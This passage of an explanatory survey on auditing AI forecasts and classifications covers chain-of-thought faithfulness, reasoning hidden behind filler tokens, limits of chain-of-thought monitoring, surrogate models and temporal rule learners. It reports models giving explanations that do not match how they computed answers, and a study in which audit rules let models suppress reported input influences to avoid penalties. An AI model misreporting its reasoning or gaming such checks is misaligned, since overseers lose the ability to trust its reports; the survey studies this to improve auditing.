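In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake, and a reader would have had trouble telling which one mattered. The first, a general suggestion to check the setup again, had no effect on the probability. The second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point.

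Consequential steps are rare. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it moved the probability by more than 0.1 with 95% confidence, and only about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's maths solutions qualified. When they asked other language models to judge from the text which steps were consequential, the best judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Training judges for the task helped considerably with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps these judges ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential. The figure was only 8–16% for correct answers, which an auditor needs to understand to tell whether a correct forecast was justified or lucky.

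The study also found that 61% of the model's responses in thinking mode favoured the correct answer from the first step, compared with 24% when that mode was off. Du and colleagues interpret this as the model having effectively solved the problems before the response begins. That seems too strong, because each of the 50 continuations could include plenty of further reasoning. The figure shows that most continuations reached the correct answer, but it doesn't show that the model could have reached it without that reasoning. The researchers make a similar point about their own measure, noting that a step in evaluating a logical formula can be strictly necessary and still have an advantage of zero if the model would always have written something equivalent.

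Judges do little better with whole chains of thought. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort Qwen3's chains into faithful and unfaithful ones across five sets of questions. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A classifier that used Qwen3's internal states reached 0.75, but it needs labelled training examples and access to those states.

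### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some reasoning never appears in writing. Baherwani and colleagues told 13 frontier models to answer immediately, and in some runs inserted a string of meaningless tokens before the answer, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi. The string was the same for every question, so it held no information about any answer. It still raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers.

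The extra tokens probably help by giving the model more positions at which to compute. When Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, Baherwani and colleagues could decode the correct answer from its activations at the animal names better than without any filler. But some of the gain in multiplication remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so computation on the question at those positions can't explain that part of the gain. Other filler strings disrupted the format of the replies and made accuracy collapse. No filler helped on multi-step arithmetic, where Qwen did very badly without written steps.

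The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve increasingly hard problems without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes this ability partly to better text prediction in pretraining and partly to changes in architecture.

### The case against, and the reply

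Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set out four conditions: the steps have to matter to the conclusion, the conclusion has to depend on the steps rather than on something else, the text has to include every critical influence, and the reasoning should be sound. They ask only for a correct account of the causes that mattered, not a description of every internal computation.

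The Norland text could fail any of these. If an auditor changes "three times" to "once" and the model still answers Ostia, the count didn't matter, even if the last line cites frequency. Barez and colleagues also cite real cases in which a model made a mistake in one step of a maths problem and later used the correct value without mentioning the correction. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by the parallel shortcuts described earlier, but when asked how it had done a sum, it answered that it had carried digits in the usual way.

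Many researchers ignore the possibility that a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its prediction. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their method or in a claim about safety. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

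The main reply is that unfaithful reasoning matters less when the task is hard. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that written reasoning may be unfaithful in simple settings, but argue that models often have to write out their reasoning to solve complex problems. A reader then sees at least part of the real computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than checking only its actions and outputs.

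The two sides agree more than the papers' titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using chains of thought for monitoring. The difference is mostly in what the reader wants from the text. A monitor can succeed by spotting one suspicious sentence in a long transcript, even if the rest is incomplete. A bank that has to explain why it declined a payment needs all the actual reasons. Even a task that requires written reasoning doesn't guarantee a complete account, since *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) finds that there are degrees of necessity and that monitoring can fail even when the reasoning is necessary.

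### Forecasts, table rows and forms

None of these experiments used a knowledge graph or a table, so applying them to structured prediction takes some inference. In many systems, the model writes no reasoning to audit. Dou and colleagues' payment classifier produces its score from a single token, and GPT-NeoX ranked Lee and colleagues' candidates by the probability of the next number. Any reasons either model gave afterwards could not have influenced its prediction.

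When a model does write before it answers, the text probably doesn't contribute to the answer in most simple cases. Marking hospitalisation as absent because a clinic note says "never admitted to hospital" takes little more than matching. An induction head can continue a list of past agreements without any written steps. Counting variables in code is perhaps the closest of the published tasks to extraction, and models could do part of it when they wrote only animal names before answering.

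Some structured tasks seem to need step-by-step reasoning, such as adding up several columns, checking whether each of a dozen visits fell within thirty days of an agreement, or keeping a long series of coreference decisions consistent. In these cases, the written reasoning is more likely to be informative, and an auditor can check much of it directly because a sum or an interval is either right or wrong.

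Forecasts are often hard, and models get many of them wrong, mainly because the future is uncertain rather than because the calculation is long. In that respect they resemble the "global facts" questions. If a model gives Ostia a probability of 0.5 and Sudmark 0.4, a stray sentence about cooling relations with Ostia in its reasoning could reverse the order. The text would then have affected the forecast without being necessary for it, and it would not show why the two countries' probabilities were so close to begin with.

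An auditor can find out which case applies fairly easily by running the same few hundred queries with and without written reasoning and comparing the accuracy. If there is no difference, the reasoning probably has little effect on average. If accuracy improves, a third run with meaningless filler of the same length would be worth adding, because part of the improvement may come from the extra tokens rather than their content.

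### What customers can see

An auditor can run these tests only on text that the vendor provides. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what the main vendors documented in May 2026. OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic had settings for the full text and for a summary. The default varied by model, and Fable and Mythos left the reasoning out by default. Google showed the model's thinking beside the response in its Agent Studio console.

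According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by The Stack, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing in the AI Security Institute's tests on long simulated cyber tasks. Fewer may be missing for a single forecast, which is a much shorter task.

A summary of the reasoning is enough for a weak version of the hint test, but if it doesn't mention the hint, the auditor can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. Corrupting a step requires the original text and a way to make the model continue from the altered version. In practice that usually means running an open model on the auditor's own machines, as Jia and Mu did.

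### How checking changes the explanation

For a table row or a list of facts, an auditor could ask the model to rate how much each input influenced its answer, instead of asking for a written explanation. Such ratings are easier to test, because the auditor can replace one input at a time and see whether the answer changes. Each replacement requires another query. Checking only the inputs that the model rated as important would take fewer queries, but *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives the model an incentive to leave inputs out.

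They define the true influence $\Delta_j$ of input $j$ as the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The model reports a number $p_j$ between 0 and 1. If the auditor checks that input, they replace it $n$ times, observe how often the answer changes, and penalise the model by the squared difference between this frequency and $p_j$. The expected penalty for a checked input is

$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}.$$

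The first term is zero when the report is honest. The second is measurement noise, which adds to the penalty even for an honest report. If the auditor chooses what to check without looking at the report, the noise doesn't depend on what the model reports, so an honest report gets the lowest penalty. But if the auditor checks inputs in proportion to their reported importance, a model can avoid the noise by reporting that no input mattered.

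Suppose that in the earlier Norland example, replacing the visit from Sudmark changes the answer 90% of the time and replacing the criticism of Ostia changes it 10% of the time. The auditor checks one fact, with three replacements. An honest model's expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.03 whichever fact the auditor picks. A model that reports zero for both facts is never checked, so it receives no penalty.

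The auditor can fix this by reserving some checks for inputs chosen regardless of the report. If 10% of the checks are reserved and split equally, each fact in the silent model's report has a 5% chance of being checked, and the expected penalty is 0.05 × (0.81 + 0.03) + 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.044. An honest report now has a lower expected penalty than that. The share needed depends on the case. If the two influences were 60% and 30%, the noise would be larger and the lies smaller, so the auditor would have to reserve about a quarter of the checks.

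Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an ideal, self-interested reporter on 4,000 real examples. When checks followed the report, the reporter hid the influence of 36.9% of the inputs by reporting it as zero. Reserving 10% of the checks raised truthful reporting to about 98%. They also tried adding a bonus for each reported input, but the reporter then claimed influence for inputs that had none.

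Actual language models are less strategic. Five commercial models chose from a menu of reports, and when the menu listed each report's expected payoff, they switched almost completely between suppression and honesty as the rule changed. When they had only a description of the rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they drifted in the predicted direction. So an auditor using today's models need not assume that they are gaming the checks, but training a model on such scores could well teach it to. The reserved checks come out of the existing budget, so there is little reason not to have them.

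The total number of queries may be a bigger obstacle. The experiments took about 14,000 extra queries per model for 800 problems, or about 18 per problem. At three replacements per column, a payment record with 300 columns would need 900. Replacing one input at a time can also miss influences that overlap. If Norland had hosted two visits from Sudmark and either alone was enough to produce the forecast, replacing one would not change the forecast, and the auditor would record an influence of zero for both.

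## Inferring a model's rule from its predictions

An auditor who can see neither a model's activations nor its written reasoning can still send it inputs and record the answers. The planted-hint tests described earlier work this way. With enough queries, the auditor can also estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, or fit a readable model that imitates the opaque one. However, different rules can produce the same answers, which makes it difficult to infer the rule the model uses.

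### Changing one input

An auditor who replaces one input and only checks whether the answer changes will miss some influences, so it helps to have the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that Norland will sign an agreement with Sudmark, and 0.6 after the auditor deletes the visit of 12 June. The answer is yes both times. But the log-odds,

$$\ell = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})},$$

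fall from 2.20 to 0.41, and the difference of 1.79 measures the visit's influence.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to eleven models by deleting one sentence at a time from prompts with yes/no questions. The method needs only two token probabilities per query, but it couldn't be used on the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't give users token probabilities.

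*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) removes columns from tables to see which ones affect the predictions of nine language models, then compares those columns with the ones the models name as important.

The auditor has to choose carefully what to put in place of a missing value. Replacing a pensioner's age with one from a random row might create a 19-year-old pensioner, and the model's answer for an impossible row reveals little about how it treats real ones.

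### Shapley values

Shapley values can pick up overlapping influences, such as those of the two visits from Sudmark described earlier, by measuring what each input adds to every possible combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when it receives only the inputs in $S$. The value of input $j$ is

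$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average amount that $j$ adds to the score over all the orders in which the auditor could reveal the inputs one by one.

Suppose the model's probability for Sudmark is 0.2 when it is shown neither visit and 0.8 when it is shown one or both. Whichever visit is revealed first adds 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each visit comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between showing the model both visits and showing it neither. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

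A second model needs both visits, so its probability is 0.2 with one and 0.8 with two. The first visit revealed adds nothing and the second adds 0.6, so each again has a Shapley value of 0.3. The two models have identical Shapley values, although the first model's rule is "either visit" and the second's is "both visits". Deleting a single visit would distinguish them, because it has no effect on the first model and lowers the second's probability from 0.8 to 0.2. An auditor should therefore check both the Shapley values and the effect of deleting each visit.

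Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because a table with 20 columns has more than a million subsets of columns, and the number doubles with each additional column. In practice, software estimates the average from a sample of the orders in which columns can be added.

### Trees from trained networks

To get a model's rule rather than a list of influences, an auditor can fit a surrogate model to its predictions. Using decision trees as surrogates goes back to TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik (1996) applied to small neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

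TREPAN trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, including its mistakes, so it first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree by repeatedly splitting the rows. An ordinary tree learner soon runs short of data, because after four even splits, 1,000 rows leave only about 60 in each branch. TREPAN can generate new rows that fit a branch and label them with the network's predictions, so it considers at least 1,000 rows before every split.

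It also chooses where to grow the tree next. For each branch $b$, it computes

$$f(b) = \text{reach}(b) \times \bigl(1 - \text{fidelity}(b)\bigr),$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity covers only those cases. A branch with 20% of cases and 90% fidelity scores 0.02. One with 5% of cases and 50% fidelity scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first. Each split can be a condition such as "at least two of these three symptoms", and Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits to keep them readable.

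The table compares the networks with TREPAN's trees and with C4.5, a standard method that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

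The trees trained to imitate a network were more accurate than those trained directly on the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter task. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN would also work on other opaque models because it needs only predictions from the network. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes several successors, including ANN-DT, which also uses an opaque model's predictions to label artificial data.

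### What 90% fidelity leaves out

Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 payments and a surrogate tree agrees with it on 900. For the other 100, the tree gives a clear reason for the opposite decision. The auditor can find these cases among past payments by comparing the two models' answers, but will have no explanation for the bank's decisions on them. If the auditor uses the tree to predict how the bank will treat future payments, about one prediction in ten will be wrong, and the tree won't show which ones.

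The disagreements may also fall mostly in the cases that matter most. If the bank's model made 100 mistakes, the tree could agree with it on 880 of the 900 correct decisions and only 20 of the mistakes. Fidelity would still be 90%, but the tree would misdescribe 80% of the mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts lists of rules from neural networks, measures fidelity on the network's errors separately for this reason.

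Rare classes cause a similar problem. If the bank's model declines 1% of payments, a surrogate that approves everything has a fidelity of 99% and is wrong about every declined payment. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here both are 0.99, so kappa is zero.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8 for a surrogate to count as faithful. (Tabular foundation models are networks that can classify the rows of an unfamiliar table from labelled examples.) The surrogate's accuracy must also be within three percentage points of the model's, and its probabilities must follow the model's closely. Finally, the two must still match after researchers disable the parts of the model that are not included in the surrogate's rule. This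 last test comes closest to showing whether the model uses the rule, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Without that access, an auditor can miss that two models give the same answers for different reasons. To find out whether researchers could study an open model in place of a closed one, Chlenski and colleagues measured how much of the variation in one model's log-odds another model could account for. The median across pairs of models was 0.718, but it was only 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence. An auditor who studied Llama in place of GPT-4o might therefore predict GPT-4o's answers fairly well and still be wrong about which sentences led to them.

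A more detailed surrogate can be more faithful but may be harder to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models. Its formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds on average, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's. But the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42.

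Rudin (2018) warns in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices. A bank choosing a model can avoid this by picking an interpretable one, but an outside auditor usually has to examine the model the bank already has.

### Looking for Claude's rule

In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki tried to find a surrogate for a frontier language model, Claude Opus 4.6. They used 19 small tables whose columns were numbered instead of named. In each run, Claude received a whole table in one message, with labels for four-fifths of the rows, and had to classify the rest in a single reply, without tools or fine-tuning.

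Many of these tables have appeared in textbooks for decades, so Claude might have known the answers already. Garnelo and Czarnecki checked this with a memorisation probe, in which they removed every row of one class from the labelled examples and asked Claude to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from its examples can't predict a class it has never seen, so all eight classical methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for tables of iris flowers and breast cancer cases, and to a large extent for wines and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded those four tables and another four on which no classical method beat guessing the most common class, which left 11.

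Memorisation is the most likely explanation, but the probe doesn't quite prove it. The standard instructions told Claude that labels were whole numbers starting from 0, so it could instead have guessed that rows unlike any of its examples belonged to a missing class. The classes in these four tables are fairly easy to tell apart, which would have made that guess easier.

On the remaining tables, Claude did much worse than the classical methods. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested five possible causes.

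| Possible cause | What they changed | Effect on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | Moved the classes apart until they no longer overlapped | Small improvement, still far behind the classical methods |
| Converting the table to text | Added a column with the correct answer to tables of up to 60 columns | Found and copied the answer nearly every time |
| Long decimal numbers | Rounded them to 1, 4 or 8 places | None |
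| Too many rows to classify at once | Asked for all, half or a quarter of them | Almost none (accuracy of 0.643, 0.634 and 0.631) |
| Too many columns | Varied the number of columns | Accuracy fell as columns increased |

Only the number of columns, or dimensionality, explained the failure. Deleting columns would also have removed information, so Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced them with varying numbers of random weighted sums of the originals. As the number of sums grew, the classical methods held steady or improved, but Claude got worse. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most tables than guessing the most common class. They also tested 20 artificial tasks in which two columns held all the information. When they spread that information over as many as 64 columns, Claude's accuracy fell rapidly and the other methods' did not.

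They then looked for a surrogate among 252 versions of classical methods. On the two-column tasks, Claude received 60 labelled points and labelled the 400 cells of a grid ten times, with the cells in different orders. Garnelo and Czarnecki took the most common answer for each cell. The best match was a Gaussian process, which gives more weight to closer labelled points and agreed with Claude on 91.6% of cells. Copying the label of the nearest point agreed with Claude on 91.0%. With two columns, Claude therefore behaves much like a distance-based method, though about 34 cells in each grid differ, mostly near the boundaries between classes. An open model, Qwen3-235B, also matched distance-based methods best.

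On the 11 main tables, nothing matched well. The best of the 252 agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. The top 30 all scored between 64.0% and 64.8%, even though they included methods as different as random forests and Gaussian processes. Perhaps Claude was following an ordinary method but guessing more often as the number of columns grew. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced some of each classical method's predictions with the most common class. For a table with $d$ columns, the probability of a replacement was

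$$z_d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a d + b)}},$$

and they tuned $a$ and $b$ for each method to match Claude as closely as possible. Agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Some of the mismatch may come from randomness in Claude's answers. Claude ran at the default setting, where the same prompt can produce different replies. If it gave its usual answer for each row only 80% of the time, no fixed rule could match it on more than 80% of rows on average. An auditor should run some prompts twice before concluding that a surrogate has missed something.

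*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a distance rule more directly, on 19 tables. For each row, the models and the rule received the eight most similar labelled rows. The rule, a vote weighted by distance, was right 85.50% of the time, and the best of the four models, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.26% of the time. Despite this similar accuracy, the vote would be an unreliable surrogate for the models. They rarely departed from it when all eight labels agreed but did so more often when the labels were mixed, so the surrogate would fail most often on those rows. The departures on mixed labels helped three of the models where no label had a majority and hurt all four where five to seven labels agreed.

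Garnelo and Czarnecki tested Qwen only on the two-column tasks, so their findings apply mainly to Claude. They used 11 tables, none with more than 690 rows, and estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens, or roughly $80, per attempt. Claude also had no tools. With them, it could have written code to fit an ordinary classifier, and an auditor could have read that code.

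Claude might also have followed a different rule if the prompt had included real column names, because it could have drawn on what it knew about blood pressure or income. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) found that four language models became substantially less accurate when the prompt left out the column names and the task description.

### Rules that Claude stated

Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked Claude for its rule. For each of the 20 two-column tasks, they gave it 160 labelled points and asked it to predict the labels of 40 more, explain in words the rule it had used, and write that rule as a formula. They then drew the boundary the formula implied and compared it with the true boundary.

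Both the predictions and the explanation fitted the data in 6 of the 20 tasks. In 4 tasks, only the predictions fitted, and in the other 10, neither did.

The explanation missed the data in 14 of 20 tasks, but it may still have described Claude correctly in some of them. If the true boundary between two classes is at 0.5, and Claude puts it at 0.3 and states a boundary of 0.3, the explanation is wrong about the data but may be entirely right about Claude. In the 10 tasks where neither the predictions nor the explanation fitted the data, the comparison can't separate this case from one in which Claude stated one wrong rule and followed another. The clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from the 4 tasks in which the predictions followed the true boundary but the stated rule did not. Even in the 6 tasks where the explanation fitted the data, Claude could have classified points by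 distance and then described the pattern it saw.

To test faithfulness, an auditor should compare the stated rule with the model's predictions instead of the correct answers. This is easy when the model supplies a formula. If the formula gives the same label as the model for 38 of 40 points, the explanation has a fidelity of 95%, whether or not the labels are right.

### Forecasts without names

For temporal knowledge graphs, the closest equivalent is the experiment described earlier, in which Lee and colleagues replaced names with numbers and saw little change in accuracy on average. They used GPT-J, a small open model, and the result rules out the idea that its accuracy depended on knowing the countries or recalling the events. The difference from the table results makes sense because GPT-J had a list of past facts to work from, while the models in *From Prompts to Trees* had no labelled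 examples.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-J ignores names when it has them. With one version of the prompt on ICEWS14, a graph of political events, GPT-J ranked the correct answer first for 28.5% of queries with names and 29.3% with numbers in their place. It could have got mostly the same queries right both times or mostly different ones, and only a query-by-query comparison would show which. The pattern behind the forecasts is also unknown, though the order of the facts probably matters. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they removed the dates, and tended to fall further when they also shuffled the facts.

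Some results also differ from the small average. On a graph of the conflict in northern Mozambique, numbers scored 7.1 points higher than names with one version of the prompt and 0.7 points lower with another. gpt-3.5-turbo, a model with extra training to follow instructions, did better with names, answering 18.6% correctly on ICEWS14 compared with 16.2% for numbers.

Later studies have tested recall in other ways. In *Bridging Graph Structure and Knowledge-Guided Editing for Interpretable Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 ranked the right answer first only about 5% of the time when asked directly about events with their real dates. *Integrate Temporal Graph Learning into LLM-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Model* (2025) applies a stricter test to Llama 2, using events from November 2023 to April 2024, which the model can't have memorised because its training data ended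 earlier.

Ahrabian, Boxer and Pujara (2026), two of whom were Lee's co-authors, tested the effect of names again with nine newer models in *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting*. They asked the models to predict the relation between countries instead of a missing country, and they shuffled the names instead of replacing them with numbers, so a prompt might refer to France as Brazil throughout. Shuffling the countries changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +1.4 points. Shuffling the relations as well changed it by between −6.8 and +9.2 points.

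So these models seem to make little use of countries' identities, but some of them do use the meanings of relations. Lee and colleagues may have seen so little change when they replaced the names of both with numbers because a number doesn't have a misleading meaning, as "assault" does when it replaces "consult". The models that improved after the shuffle had perhaps been relying on the usual meanings at the expense of the listed history.

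Ahrabian and colleagues also found that the models seldom beat simple rules. When the prompt listed past facts involving the countries in the query, the best of the nine models was right 40.6% of the time. Always choosing the most frequent relation, a rule anyone can check by counting, was right 43.3% of the time.

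## Rules learned from data without a language model

Rule learners extend the kind of counting that beat the language models in Ahrabian and colleagues' test. They search the recorded facts for patterns, count how often each pattern held, and pass the results to a symbolic reasoner, which makes the forecasts. The program can print the rule it used, so an auditor doesn't have to infer it from the predictions.

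### Forecasting by repetition

The simplest approach is to predict that whatever happened before will happen again. Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, turned this idea into a standard of comparison called the recurrency baseline. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, it gives a candidate $o$ the score

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{k} 2^{-\lambda (t-k)},$$

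where $t$ is the time of the query and the sum covers every earlier time $k$ at which the same subject and relation had the object $o$. The number $\lambda$ controls how quickly old facts lose weight. At $\lambda = 0$, the baseline counts how often each candidate occurred. At $\lambda = 1$ or more, the latest occurrence outweighs all the earlier ones combined.

The best value of $\lambda$ differs between relations. The footballer Marta played for Los Angeles Sol in 2009 after four years at Umeå, and her latest club is the better guess for 2010. But between 2001 and 2009, Bayern Munich won the German league five times and Wolfsburg only once, in 2009, so frequency is the better guide to the next champion. The baseline therefore uses a separate $\lambda$ for each relation, chosen by testing several values on held-out data.

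In the five-line Norland history, Ostia leads by three agreements to two at $\lambda = 0$, and Sudmark leads by 0.56 to 0.41 at $\lambda = 1$. The forecast switches from Ostia to Sudmark at about $\lambda = 0.6$. The choice depends on one number that an auditor can read, unlike in a transformer.

For objects that the subject has never had before, the baseline falls back on how often they occur with the relation in general. In a comparison with 11 published methods on five datasets, it came first on two datasets, GDELT (events from world news, recorded every 15 minutes) and YAGO (yearly facts about people and organisations). Most of the methods beat it on ICEWS14, where only 52.4% of the test facts had occurred before, compared with 92.7% on YAGO.

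The baseline also helped Gastinger and colleagues find strange errors in other models. They looked for YAGO queries where a model ranked an answer that had never been true above the correct answer, which had also been true the year before. Timetraveler, a model trained by reinforcement learning, predicted that the Baseball Ground, a stadium, played for Derby County. They found 149 such errors in the predictions of xERTE, a neural model introduced in *Explainable Subgraph Reasoning for Forecasting on Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2020). In 147 of them, xERTE answered with the entity already named in the query, for example predicting that John is married to John.

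### Confidence and smoothing

Exact repetition can't predict the first agreement between two countries. Predicting it requires a rule that connects different relations, such as the earlier invented rule about visits, which has a confidence of 30/40.

Confidence is unreliable when the counts are small. A rule that matched two past cases and was right both times has a confidence of 1, which would put it above the rule about visits. Rule learners can correct for this by adding a constant $P$ to the denominator:

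$$\text{conf} = \frac{\text{cases where body and head both held}}{\text{cases where the body held} + P}.$$

This has the same effect as assuming that the rule failed another $P$ times. *CountTRuCoLa* (Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2025) uses $P = 30$ for ICEWS14. The rule about visits then scores 30/70, or 0.43, and the rule with two cases scores 2/32, or 0.06. This ranks the two rules sensibly, but 0.43 is no longer a success rate, since the rule about visits was right three-quarters of the time. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw counts as well.

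### TLogic

A graph with hundreds of relations allows a vast number of rules, so a learner needs a way to find promising ones. Wang and colleagues' LLM-DA uses a language model to propose them. *TLogic* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead finds them with random walks through the graph.

To learn a rule, TLogic starts from a known fact, such as (Angela Merkel, consult, Barack Obama, 9 August 2014). From Obama, it steps to an earlier fact that involves him, and it can take further steps as long as it never moves forward in time. If the last step doesn't lead back to Merkel, TLogic abandons the walk. The shortest walk takes one step back, for example to a telephone discussion between the two on 22 July. TLogic then replaces the names and dates with variables, which gives the rule that if X discusses something by telephone with Y, X will later consult Y. It is more likely to choose steps between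 facts that are close in time, because related events often happen close together.

To estimate a rule's confidence, TLogic samples 500 past cases that match the body and counts how many had the predicted event at any later time. The telephone rule scores 0.57. This test is lenient because a call in January counts as a success even if the consultation came in December. The confidence is therefore of little use for predicting whether a consultation will happen on a particular day.

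TLogic makes up for this with a second term that favours recent evidence. Its score for a candidate is

$$f = a \cdot \text{conf} + (1-a)\, e^{-\lambda (t_q - t_1)},$$

where $t_q$ is the date of the query and $t_1$ is the date of the earliest fact that matches the body. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ per day. The call took place 18 days before the consultation, so Obama scores 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.37. If the call had been the day before, he would have scored 0.74.

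On ICEWS14's validation data, TLogic's confidence term, which uses the rule's past record, gave an MRR of 0.387 alone. The time term, which uses the age of the evidence, did slightly better alone, at 0.408. Together they gave 0.437.

Since the rules contain variables instead of names, they also work for entities that weren't in the training data. Liu and colleagues applied rules learned from the events of 2014 to ICEWS18, which covers 2018 and has about three times as many entities. Some of these, such as Donald Trump, are missing from the earlier graph. The 2014 rules had an MRR of 0.292, compared with 0.298 for rules learned from ICEWS18 itself.

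### Four types of rule

TLogic's rules can have up to three facts in the body, but the rules with only one reached an MRR of 0.412 alone, not far below the 0.437 for all the rules together. CountTRuCoLa, the more recent rule learner from the University of Mannheim, never uses more than one fact in the body. It has four types of rule, shown here with examples from the paper.

| Type | Example | Evidence |
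|---|---|---|
| xy-rule | If X dated Y, X will get engaged to Y | Earlier facts about the same pair |
| c-rule | If X was born in Amsterdam, X will study at the University of Amsterdam | Earlier facts linking X to a particular entity |
| f-rule | If Kim eats something, it will be pizza | How often Kim has eaten pizza |
| z-rule | If someone eats something, it will be pizza | How often anyone has eaten pizza |

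An xy-rule with the same relation in its head and body predicts repetition, so CountTRuCoLa includes the main idea of the recurrency baseline. The f-rules and z-rules don't depend on any particular past event, and the evidence an auditor can get for them is a count.

The xy-rules matter most on ICEWS14. Removing them lowered MRR (multiplied by 100 from here on) from 45.0 to 39.0, while removing any other rule type lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

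### A confidence that changes with time

The f-rules and z-rules have a fixed confidence. For the other two types, confidence depends on how recently and how often the body held. Let $\delta$ be the number of time steps since the latest matching fact, and $n$ the number of matching facts in the last $W$ steps. The confidence is the sum of a recency term and a frequency term:

$$\text{conf} = \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{1+\varphi}\left(2^{-\lambda(\delta-1)} + \varphi\right)}_{\text{recency}} + \underbrace{\min\!\left(\max\!\left(\rho\,\frac{n}{W} + \frac{\kappa}{\delta},\, -\gamma\right),\, \gamma\right)}_{\text{frequency}}.$$

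Each rule has its own six parameters:

- $\alpha$ is the value of the recency term when the latest matching fact is one step old.
- $\lambda$ controls how fast that value falls as the fact gets older.
- $\varphi$ sets a floor, so that very old facts can still count for something.
- $\rho$ is the amount added for frequent matches.
- $\kappa$ shifts the frequency term up or down, with most effect when the latest match is recent.
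- $\gamma$ keeps the frequency term between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$.

Suppose a rule has $\alpha = 0.44$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 0.25$. Its recency term is 0.44 after one day and 0.26 after three, and it never falls below 0.09. An auditor can plot this curve against the past cases and check whether it fits.

CountTRuCoLa learns the parameters of a rule about consultations from every occasion in the training data when X consulted somebody. For each candidate, it records when the rule's body had held and whether X consulted that candidate. It then smooths the observed success rates separately for each value of $\delta$, fits the recency term to them by least squares, and fits the frequency term to what remains. On ICEWS14, a fixed confidence for every rule gave an MRR of 39.9, the recency term alone gave 44.7, and both terms gave 45.0.

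The training cases include only occasions when X consulted somebody. A confidence of 0.4 for Merkel is therefore an estimated 40% chance that if X consults somebody, it will be Merkel, not a 40% chance that X will consult her on a given day.

### Combining several rules

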